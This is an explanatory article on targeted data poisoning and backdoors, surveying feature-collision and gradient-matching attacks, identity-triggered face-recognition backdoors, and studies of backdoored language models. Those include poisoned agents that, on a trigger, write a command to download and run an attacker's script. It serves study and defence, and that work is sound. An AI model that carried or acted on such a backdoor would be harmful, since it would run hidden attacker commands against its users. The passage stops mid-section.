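# Data poisoning aimed at one individual: why aggregate tests miss it and what can detect it

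## What targeted poisoning is

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the records from which a machine-learning model learns. Targeted poisoning is its narrow form: the attacker wants one chosen person or input to get a different output, and every other output to stay as it was. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe how this could work against face recognition. An attacker leaves a few photographs on the web. They look ordinary, and a careful person would label them correctly. A scraper, meaning a program that collects web data in bulk, copies them into a training set along with everything else it finds. After training, the system takes one particular person for somebody else, while everyone else who steps up to the camera gets the right name. The attacker has not broken into anything, has not chosen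 a single label and has not touched the camera. (The face system is an illustration. The experiments in the paper used pictures of dogs, fish, frogs and aeroplanes.)

### How a model learns from records

A record is one training example, such as a photograph with a name, a loan file with its outcome, or a document. In the most common kind of training, each record has an input x (the loan file) and a label y (repaid or defaulted). The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ. It takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x; θ).

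Training needs a measure of error. The loss ℓ is a number that is small when the prediction agrees with the label and large when it does not, and the training program averages it over all n records:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The gradient of L, written ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the average loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. It then recalculates the slopes and repeats, often many thousands of times.

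Every record has a term in that sum and therefore affects the weights, so anyone who can write a record has some influence over the finished model. The formula does not depend on who supplied the record or why.

Each loan file can be plotted as a point on a chart, with income on one axis and debt on the other. A trained model divides the chart into a region where it predicts repayment and a region where it predicts default, and the line between them is the decision boundary. That line is straight in a simple model, but in a large neural network it can bend around a single point. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason such networks are vulnerable to poisoning, because they have enough capacity to memorise a few odd records without getting noticeably worse on normal ones.

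A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. The numbers just before the final layer summarize the image. In one network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, there were 2,048 of them. If these numbers are treated as coordinates, every image becomes a point in what researchers call feature space, where images that the network treats as alike lie close together. The final layer draws its decision boundary in this space. The attack on the face system depends on the fact that two pictures can look quite different to a person and still land on almost the same point.

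Few organisations train a large network from scratch. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual shortcut, fine-tuning, in which the user downloads a model that somebody else has trained and briefly continues training it on a smaller set of records. Sometimes only the final layer changes. Fine-tuning saves a lot of money, but it means that a lender with a few thousand files inherits weights trained on records it has never seen. Each of the lender's own records also counts for more in the average, because there are fewer of them.

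Before deploying the model, the developer tests it on a held-out test set, which contains records not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs the model gets right. If that figure is satisfactory, Cinà and colleagues write, the user assumes that the model will do as well on other data and deploys it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the target receives the outcome the attacker wanted. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives both measures for hidden triggers, and they apply to targeted attacks generally. The attacker wants a high success rate and an unchanged clean accuracy.

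### Telling the attacks apart

The early poisoning attacks were indiscriminate, meaning that they aimed to make a model useless to everybody. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date the first to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008 researchers showed that spam filled with words from legitimate email could teach a filter to reject legitimate email. Indiscriminate poisoning still has supporters, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a campaign to use it on chatbots. The damage usually shows up in the owner's routine performance figures. Cinà and colleagues explain how targeted poisoning differs, using a classifier that sorts dogs from parrots. Indiscriminate poisoning shifts the whole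 boundary between the two classes, and the classifier starts to get new pictures of all kinds wrong. Targeted poisoning changes the boundary around one particular dog, so that the classifier gets that dog wrong but still puts nearly all the other animals on the correct side.

Vassilev and colleagues describe an intermediate case, subpopulation poisoning, which changes the predictions for everyone who shares a few chosen features, such as loan applicants in one age band from one town. The difference hardly matters to a person refused a loan, but an auditor has more evidence because there are other victims to compare.

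How poisoned records look depends largely on who controls the labels. An attacker who can write labels need only insert a few records that resemble the target but carry the wrong label, and the model learns the wrong answer. A reviewer who looks at those records has a fair chance of spotting them. That chance mostly disappears in clean-label poisoning, where every altered record still carries the label a careful human would give it. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, a company floods people with spam that mentions a competitor's name, until their spam filters associate the name with spam and block the competitor's genuine promotions. The company's emails really are spam, so a reviewer who checked the labels would find nothing to correct. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers study targeted poisoning mostly in this clean-label form, because in many real systems the labels come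 from a source the attacker cannot reach, such as antivirus software that classifies files the public submits.

In the face recognition case, the target does nothing unusual. The camera takes a normal picture and the system gives the wrong answer. A backdoor generally works differently, because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. In the standard demonstration, a classifier reads traffic signs correctly until a yellow sticker appears on a stop sign, which it then reads as a speed limit sign. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. Somebody has to put the sticker on the sign or the glasses on the face, so the attacker needs to influence both the training and the input at the moment of decision. A person who wears the trigger is probably cooperating with the attacker, while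 the target of a trigger-free attack may be a victim who doesn't know anything has happened. A trigger also gives an auditor something to look for in the input. The distinction between the two kinds of attack is less clear when the trigger is something the person always has, such as their own face.

Authors classify backdoors differently. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats them as a special case of targeted poisoning, whereas Vassilev and colleagues list the two separately. Backdoors also do not always involve false labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) covers some that rely on false labels and others whose poisoned records are all labeled correctly.

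An attacker may also alter the model's weights instead of its training data, which is known as model poisoning. Someone with access to the finished model can retrain it to add a hidden behaviour and then distribute it. In federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and send updates to a central server, any participant can send a malicious update. Even a complete audit of the training data would not reveal that someone changed the weights afterwards.

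All of these attacks come before the decision. In evasion, the attacker changes the input at decision time and leaves the training data and model alone. A printed sticker that makes an untampered classifier misread a stop sign is evasion, but if somebody trained the classifier to respond to the sticker, the attack is a backdoor. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a staffed security desk, where poisoning still works but evasion may be impossible because the attacker cannot alter what the camera sees while a guard is watching.

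European law also distinguishes between these categories. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, on the accuracy and security rules of the EU's AI Act, lists data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples (inputs built for evasion) among the attacks that high-risk systems need measures to prevent. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

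### Who is in a position to do it

To poison a model, a member of the public needs only to publish something that a scraper will collect. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites a well-known measurement showing that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M by buying expired web domains to which the dataset still pointed. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, so that share is some 40,000 images. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the same route and stresses that the attacker needs no access to the model. Poisoning a language model can take far fewer items. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, reports a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which 250 tampered documents were enough to open a backdoor.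 That backdoor relied on a trigger, so the result does not show that 250 documents would change a model's answer about one named person.

Suppliers have more direct access to the model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which studies AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software), separates an attacker who gets poisoned records into a developer's fine-tuning data from one who publishes a pre-trained model that already contains a backdoor. In the second case, the backdoor may survive even if the developer fine-tunes on clean data. In *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss the same two routes, poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), as ways to hijack coding agents.

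A hired trainer has the most freedom of any outsider. The customer supplies the data and a description of the model, then checks the trained model on test records the trainer has never seen. Cinà and colleagues point out that a dishonest trainer can pass this check just by keeping accuracy high. When they wrote, the published attacks in this setting were backdoors and nobody had demonstrated targeting without a trigger, but they saw nothing that ruled it out. Insiders may have the same access, so Cinà and colleagues recommend limiting who can change training data and logging who does.

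| Attacker | What they can alter | What they can mount |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public whose photographs, pages or emails end up in the training data | The content of their own records, seldom the labels | Clean-label targeted poisoning and clean-label backdoors; indiscriminate poisoning, given enough volume |
| Data supplier | Content and labels of everything in the delivery | Any data poisoning, with true or false labels |
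| Insider | Records and labels; with wider access, also training code and weights | Any data poisoning; model poisoning |
| Model publisher | Weights of the pre-trained model, but not the buyer's own records | Model poisoning, including backdoors that may survive fine-tuning |
| Hired trainer | The training run and the weights, but not the buyer's private test set | Any data or model poisoning that leaves test accuracy high |

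Evasion requires none of these positions. Anyone who can submit or tamper with an input can try it.

It is hard to say how often people do any of this. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training, and they list only a few documented cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted near-copies of a ransomware sample to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. None of these attacks aimed at a single person, but that is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful attack on one individual gives almost nobody a reason to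 investigate.

### The auditor's question

When a model refuses someone a loan, the refusal may be correct, it may be an unintended error, or an attacker may have caused it by poisoning the training data. A model with 98% clean accuracy gets about one ordinary case in fifty wrong. The applicant and the lender see the same letter in all three cases, so whether the decision looks odd or reasonable is only weak evidence of whether there was an attack.

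An auditor therefore has to ask what evidence would show that nobody rigged a particular decision about one person. However good the model's general record is, the evidence has to concern that decision. It also has to cover every place where an attacker could have acted, including the scraped photographs, the model's weights and the file the applicant submitted.

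## How a few altered records change one prediction

A clean-label attacker has to find correctly labelled records that push the model towards a wrong answer on a different record. *Poison Frogs* (Shafahi et al., 2018) introduced one method, feature collision.

### Feature collision

The attacker starts from two pictures. The target t is the one the model should get wrong, say a fish. The base b is an ordinary picture from the class in which the attacker wants the target to end up, say a dog. The attacker then searches for a picture x that makes this quantity as small as possible:

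‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

In this formula, f is the network without its final layer, so f(x) is the picture's position in feature space. The first term is the squared distance between x and the target in that space. The second is the squared distance between x and the base picture, measured pixel by pixel, and β sets how heavily it counts. The search would return the dog picture unchanged if β were huge, and could return the fish if β were zero. At a suitable value in between, it returns a picture that any person would call a dog but that lies at almost the same point in feature space as the fish. Such pictures exist because f is a complicated function with far more inputs than outputs, so many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large move in feature space.

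A model trained on clean data would classify this picture as a fish because it lies among the fish. But the picture is labeled dog, so its loss is high once it is added to the training set, and the training program adjusts the weights until the picture falls on the dog side of the boundary. The target fish lies at nearly the same point, so it usually ends up on the dog side too. Training does not correct this error because the target is not in the training set and so does not contribute to the average loss.

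Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They retrained only the final layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each and one poisoned picture. They ran the experiment 1,099 times with a different test picture as the target each time, and the attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Accuracy on unaltered test pictures was 99.5% without the attack. It fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or roughly two pictures in a test set of about 1,100, and by 0.4 points in the worst run. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang, which used influence functions (estimates of how much each record affects a prediction), had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

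The perfect score owes a lot to the setup, as Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for each class and only 1,801 records to fit. A little algebra shows why that matters. Leaving out a constant, the layer gives each picture a score w·f(x), the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and the model answers "dog" if the score is positive. With 1,800 clean records in a space of 2,048 dimensions, there is always some direction v at right angles to all of them, so that v·f(xᵢ) = 0 for every clean record. Adding v to the weights leaves their scores exactly as they were:

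(w + v)·f(xᵢ) = w·f(xᵢ)

The score of the poisoned record p changes by v·f(p), which is generally not zero, and a longer v makes the change as large as needed. The target's score changes by almost the same amount, v·f(t), because f(t) is almost equal to f(p). The scores of ordinary test pictures change much less because those pictures resemble the training pictures.

Training doesn't have to find exactly this solution, but its existence helps explain why the boundary in the paper turned by 23 degrees on average while accuracy barely changed. On a flat chart, turning the line that far would put many points on the wrong side. Shafahi and colleagues also added cats as a third class, which raised the number of clean records to 2,700 and the number of weights to 6,144. The attack again succeeded on all 100 targets they tried. A lender that retrains only the final layer of a large network on a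 few thousand files may be in a similar position.

One poisoned record is a delicate thing to rely on. If the victim's network differs slightly from the one the attacker used, two points that coincided in the attacker's copy may be some distance apart in the victim's. Later attacks therefore surround the target with several poisoned records. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, describe one called Convex Polytope, which places the records so that the target is a weighted average of them:

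f(t) ≈ Σ cⱼ f(pⱼ), where every cⱼ ≥ 0 and the cⱼ add up to 1

If training gives every pⱼ a positive score, the target's score must also be positive, because it is an average of theirs. This means a flat boundary can't separate the target from a group that surrounds it. Another version, Bullseye Polytope, puts the target near the middle of the group, which leaves more room for error.

### When every layer trains

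The argument so far assumes that feature space stays fixed. Shafahi and colleagues also attacked a small network in which every layer could change. The network had already been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. A single poisoned frog picture failed to change the prediction for the targeted aeroplane. The boundary in the final layer stayed where it was. Instead, the early layers changed until the poisoned frog was back among the other frogs in feature space, while the aeroplane remained among the aeroplanes. The collision had exploited a flaw in the early layers, which training on the poisoned record corrected.

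To get round this, they used about 50 poisoned records made from different base pictures, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. The network could not easily separate all of them from the target, so the target moved with them into the wrong class. With 50 records, about a thousandth of the training set, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. The boundary again turned by only a fraction of a degree, but here the attack worked by moving the target across it, rather than by moving the boundary as in the dog-and-fish experiment. The network was weak even by 2018 standards, with a clean accuracy of 74.5%.

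### Gradient matching

Networks trained from random weights are harder still to poison, because the attacker has no fixed feature space to target. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that works on them. In its example, a security system classifies pictures of luggage, and an attacker wants it to classify one particular bag as safe.

Suppose the attacker could add a picture of the bag, t, to the training set with the false label "safe". Write g(x, y) for the gradient of the loss on input x with label y. The false record would contribute g(t, safe) to the training program's steps, and those steps would make "safe" the model's answer for that bag. The attacker cannot add this record. However, the program acts only on the combined gradient of its records, so other records can supply the same push. The attacker takes P pictures that really are safe luggage and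 changes each one by a small amount Δᵢ, chosen so that

(1/P) Σ g(xᵢ + Δᵢ, safe) ≈ g(t, safe)

The sizes of gradients vary greatly during training, so Geiping and colleagues match only their direction. That is enough if the steps are small. When the program takes a step of size η against its training gradient G, the loss on the bag's false label changes by about −η G·g(t, safe). The loss therefore falls when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. As the program fits its correctly labelled data, it also fits the bag's false label, even though no training record gives the bag that label.

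Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming the gradients stay aligned throughout training. That is a strong assumption because the attacker calculates the match on one finished model, while the victim's weights start elsewhere and pass through many other values. They tested it on ResNet-18, a standard network, and found that the average alignment stayed positive throughout a poisoned run, whereas training in a clean run mostly pushed against the false label.

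To keep the pictures looking normal, the attack limits how much each pixel value can change on its scale of 0 to 255. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned (500 pictures) and a limit of 16, it succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18 trained from random weights. The feature-collision objective succeeded 1.25% of the time in the same setup. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with a limit of 8 and 0.05% of the photographs poisoned, or about 600 out of more than a million. Preparing those photographs took less than four hours on a graphics processor.

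They also ran a small test on Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model of undisclosed design on data the customer uploads. The wrong label was the model's top guess in one of five runs and among its top five guesses in all five. These runs allowed larger pixel changes and involved only one target, so they are weak evidence about such services.

### Why the other predictions stay the same

A change strong enough to relabel the target usually doesn't upset other predictions, largely because of how large models treat rare records. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) describes each class of data as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include close-ups, birds in foliage, birds in the sky and many species of each. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so some appear in the training set exactly once.

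A record that is the only one of its kind may represent a small group that will turn up again, or it may be an outlier or a labelling error, and there is no way to tell which from the record alone. Because ignoring small groups lowers accuracy, the most accurate strategy is to fit every such record, including the errors. In one of Feldman's numerical examples, with 50,000 records and 50,000 possible subpopulations, about 17% of the records are the only ones from their subpopulations, and a method that failed to fit them would have an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable.

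Feldman defines the memorisation of record i as a difference between two probabilities:

Pr[the model gets record i right after training on all the records] − Pr[the model gets record i right after training on all the others]

A value near 1 means that the model gets the record right only because it trained on it. Feldman also assumes "coupling", meaning that the model's predictions on records from the same subpopulation are correlated. He was writing about accuracy and privacy, but the argument extends to poisoning. In a feature-collision attack, the poisoned record acts like the only known member of a tiny subpopulation that also contains the target. The model fits this record as it would fit a real rare case, which changes the prediction for the target but for hardly anyone else, because few others are close enough to be affected.

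A developer can't simply disable memorisation. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the subject, repeats Feldman's point that mislabelled records are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups. Limiting memorisation also tends to reduce accuracy most for less common groups, who are often the people an auditor is most worried about. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples help models handle new combinations of features, which if anything strengthens the case for keeping memorisation.

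*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings behind results like Feldman's carry over to typical datasets. Feldman's account also fits gradient matching less well, because that attack spreads its effect over hundreds of records that need not be rare or lie near the target. The gradients explain this attack better. A training step changes the loss on any other input z by about −η G·g(z, y), and the poisoned part of G adds little to this change if z's gradient has little in common with the target's.

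*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) shows the same local effect on tables of numbers, which are closer to loan files than pictures of frogs are. Alparslan used 30 public datasets, gave the model at most 2,400 labelled rows in each run, and replaced one row with an exact copy of the target carrying the wrong label. This is not a clean-label attack, and a search for duplicates would find it. With a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, the replacement reversed 98.7% of the previously correct predictions for targets. It reversed 52% with CatBoost, another method based on trees, and 1.8% with logistic regression, which draws a single straight boundary and so can't easily make an exception for one person. Logistic regression was also the least accurate of the models on clean data, as one would expect from Feldman's argument.

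Alparslan mainly tested two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, which read the labelled rows when making a prediction instead of training on them. Adding one copy of the target row with a false label reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, and three copies reversed nearly all of them. On the remaining rows, the AUC (where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect) changed by at most 0.001 on average. A copy with the true label did almost no harm, so the false label caused the reversals. A single false copy never reversed the prediction if the table already held a genuine duplicate of the target with the right label. With models of this kind, the attacker can delete the planted row after the decision is made, and an auditor who inspects the table later will find nothing wrong.

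### How well the attacks hold up

The early success rates came from favourable conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues reran several attacks, changing one condition at a time. With 50 poisoned records against a small network, feature collision initially succeeded 92% of the time. Its success rate fell to 51% under a more usual training recipe, which included random flips and crops of the training pictures, and Convex Polytope's fell from 88% to 19%. Both attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim's network had a different design from the attacker's. Some of the supposedly clean pictures were visibly distorted, including an unrecognisable cat. When the researchers mirrored the target picture left to right, feature collision worked only 7% of the time.

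The last result is a serious problem for an attack on a face recognition system, because a camera never takes the same picture twice and the attacker would need the wrong answer to hold over a range of photographs. The objective in *Witches' Brew* can include several target pictures at once, which may help. The problem is much smaller for a loan file, which is a fixed list of numbers that the attacker may know in advance, especially if the attacker is the applicant.

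Researchers overcame some of the other weaknesses. Geiping and colleagues found that random flips and crops cut their attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate rose to 91% when they accounted for these changes in preparing the poisoned records. In 2026, *SAGE* reported new runs of three attacks without any defence, based on Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives CIFAR-10 success rates from both *SAGE* and the benchmark.

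| Attack | 2020, fine-tuned, attacker has the network | 2020, fine-tuned, attacker lacks the network | 2020, trained from scratch | *SAGE*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 15–35% (fine-tuned, attacker has the network) |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 95–100% (fine-tuned, attacker has the network) |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 75–100% (trained from scratch) |

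The original form of feature collision now seems to be only of historical interest, unlike its successor. The two figures for gradient matching differ partly because the 2020 figure is an average over three network designs, only one of which the attacker had used to prepare the records. In Geiping and colleagues' own run of the benchmark, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on that design and 8% on the least similar one. Preparing the records on all three designs raised the 8% to 35%. *SAGE* used a single design and allowed larger pixel changes in some runs. Its figure is still 75% at the same pixel limit, but each of its figures comes from 20 trials, so chance may explain some of the remaining gap.

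In a larger experiment, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes. They tried to move each picture into each of the nine other classes, with 1% of the data poisoned and eight training runs per attempt. The average success rate was 79%, but results varied widely with the target and the class the attacker wanted. 59% of the attempts worked in every run, while 17% worked in fewer than four runs out of ten. In a separate test on pictures of dogs, poisoning 0.1% of the data still gave success rates of 26% for a group of hard targets and 66% for a group of easy ones. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the clean data, the network design and the training method, and they note that success drops severely without this knowledge.

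These attacks are fragile when an outsider has to guess how the victim trains the model. They are much less fragile when the victim fine-tunes a well-known public model, because the attacker can download the same model. An insider or a hired trainer doesn't have to guess. A low average success rate across many targets also doesn't rule out poisoning in the one decision an auditor is examining.

Most of this evidence comes from small pictures and network designs that are about a decade old. The more recent results on larger models mostly concern CLIP, which learns from pairs of pictures and captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) reports attacks that each targeted a single picture, tested on versions of CLIP trained from scratch without a defence.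 They succeeded 69%, 75% and 94% of the time on three datasets, with at most 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) chose the poisoned captions more carefully and succeeded up to 96% of the time, without knowing the model's design or training settings. The captions were false in both cases, so a person comparing them with the pictures could have caught them, but the original CLIP trained on 400 million pairs, too many to check by hand.

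The evidence on vision transformers, the design behind many current image models, comes from backdoors. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) tested a clean-label trigger on several designs and found the highest success rates on vision transformers, which it attributes to their greater capacity. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) reports 100% success on CLIP with 0.1% of the records poisoned and clean accuracy of about 97%. A model learns a trigger more easily than an exception for one picture, because the same feature recurs in many poisoned records, so success rates for a single target could well be lower. But these results give no reason to think the newer designs are safer.

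## Backdoors that act on one person or a narrow kind of input

If a backdoor's trigger is something one person always has, the backdoor acts on that person everywhere, without any action on their part. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) built such backdoors into a face recognition system, using a person's identity as the trigger. They changed the weights of a trained model and not its training data, so this is model poisoning rather than data poisoning.

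### A face as the trigger

A passport gate has to recognise travellers who were not in its training data, so it can't have one output for each person. Instead, it compares two photographs, one from the passport and one from the camera. The same network turns each photograph into a point in feature space, which has 512 dimensions in FaceNet, the system that Zehavi and colleagues attacked. Picture an arrow from the centre of the space to each point. The system measures the angle θ between the two arrows, u and v:

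cos θ = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A face-verification system represents each photograph as a vector and reports a match if the angle between two vectors is below a threshold. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the comparison depend only on their directions. In a well-trained system, the vectors for one person's photographs form a narrow cone, and the cones of different people are nearly at right angles to each other.

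The network's last layer is a grid of weights, and a change to those weights can flatten the space along any one direction. Suppose the attacker flattens it along x, the direction at the centre of the target's cone. Each of the target's arrows has a long part along x and a short remainder r, which is the amount by which that photograph differs from the person's average photograph:

v = ax + r

Flattening removes ax and leaves r. It is like pressing a globe flat onto the plane of its equator, with the target's cone at the north pole. The target's arrows, which all pointed roughly north, are now short and point outwards in every direction. The system compares only the angles between arrows, which are now large, so it reports that two photographs of the target show different people. The angles between other people's photographs hardly change, because on average only 1/512 of the squared length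 of an unrelated arrow lies along x.

To merge two people, the attacker flattens the space along the line that joins the centres of their cones. This moves both centres to the same point, so the system mistakes each person for the other. The merged cone is wider than either original, which would cause some misses, so Zehavi and colleagues stretch the space along the cone's new direction to correct for this.

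They tried the first attack on ten celebrities, using 90% of each person's photographs to find the direction and the rest to test the result. The system failed to match two photographs of the same celebrity in 97.02% to 98.31% of comparisons for each celebrity. After they merged the identities of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, it matched the two actors in 98.47% of comparisons. Clean accuracy started at 99.35% on a standard set of 6,000 pairs of photographs. It fell by less than 0.05 percentage points, or three pairs, in most of the experiments, and by at most 0.12 points with a single celebrity backdoor. Putting all ten backdoors in the same model lowered clean accuracy by 0.48 points, or about 29 pairs, and each backdoor still worked more than 96% of the time. Several attackers could therefore each add a backdoor to one model without knowing about the others.

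Unlike feature collision, these backdoors work reliably on photographs the attacker has never seen, even when the attacker does not control the pose, the lighting or the stored reference pictures. The attacker needs photographs only of the target.

A stricter threshold gives some protection against an attack that makes the system confuse two people, but it helps an attack that stops the system from recognising one person. Zehavi and colleagues repeated their tests with a harder set of pairs, in which the different people look alike and the best threshold is stricter. The average success rate for merging two randomly chosen people fell from 94.82% to 77.48%, while the rate for hiding one person rose from 97.41% to 99.48%.

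All of these figures are for an attacker who can edit the model's weights, perhaps by downloading a public model and republishing it as an improved version. They are not evidence that a few photographs left on the web could do the same. Zehavi and colleagues knew of only one data-poisoning attack on systems that compare pairs of faces, and it required the attacker to control the stored reference photographs, which an outsider is unlikely to be able to do at a border.

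### How many documents it takes

Someone who wants to poison a language model may only need to publish text. In pretraining, these models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of documents. Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a percentage of that collection, which implied that larger models were safer because an attacker would have to write far more. The 250-document result mentioned earlier, from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), contradicts this.

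Researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for a model with 13 billion weights.

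Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed the pretraining of an open model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned records the model had read, and hardly at all on their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean records from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger seldom activated the backdoors.

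These were simple reactions to phrases that ordinary text is unlikely to contain, so the clean documents gave the model few examples of a different response. But further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### A trigger in the victim's own request

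A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives post-training in agents that run commands on the user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. These documents linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The researchers then turned each model into a working agent with three rounds of clean post-training, first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on command-line exercises that a program could grade.

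One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing the name of a particular AI company. Anyone working on that company's machines might include such a path in a routine request and set off the backdoor without the attacker's help. The backdoor worked just as well on paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents, so the model had learned the general pattern.

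With the ordinary string, the largest model's success rate averaged only 30.2% before post-training, and ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across three training runs, because the model had not yet been trained on the format of a conversation with a user. The rate rose to 92.0% after the first round of post-training, and was 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Clean post-training therefore made the backdoor easier to trigger, and an auditor who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed it. On requests without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and agents trained without poison never produced it.

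Hu and colleagues calculated the 92.7% figure by generating 32 responses to each request and counting a success if at least one contained the attacker's command. The table compares this figure with the average success rate of a single attempt, after all three rounds of post-training.

| Weights | Ordinary string, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
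|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-attempt measure suits an attacker who needs only one success in many attempts, since a deployed agent may meet the trigger thousands of times. For a user who makes one request, the single-attempt figure is more relevant. It is about one in two for the largest model and ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across training runs. The risk also differs between requests. If every request had carried the same 50.9% chance, practically all of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, yet 7.3% never did. An auditor who replays a suspicious request once and gets a normal answer therefore learns little. Neither measure shows that an attack would have succeeded, because Hu and colleagues checked the commands the agent wrote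 but did not run them. Another model judged that 98.5% of a sample of commands from the ordinary-string trigger would have run as written.

The attack used far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller numbers of poisoned documents with the rare string, training the largest model once for each number. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, 1.4% of requests produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. Scaling up from that percentage, the main experiments used about 500,000 documents. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easier than teaching it to run a particular command after several rounds of retraining, so 250 documents may not be enough for every behaviour. It is still unknown how few documents would be enough with the ordinary string, which was a much stronger trigger.

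### A task as the trigger

A backdoor can also be triggered by the type of task a user requests. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned records taught a model to include a chosen item, such as a year or a country, in its answers to one task. In the main experiment, any request to write a poem from a title triggered this behavior.

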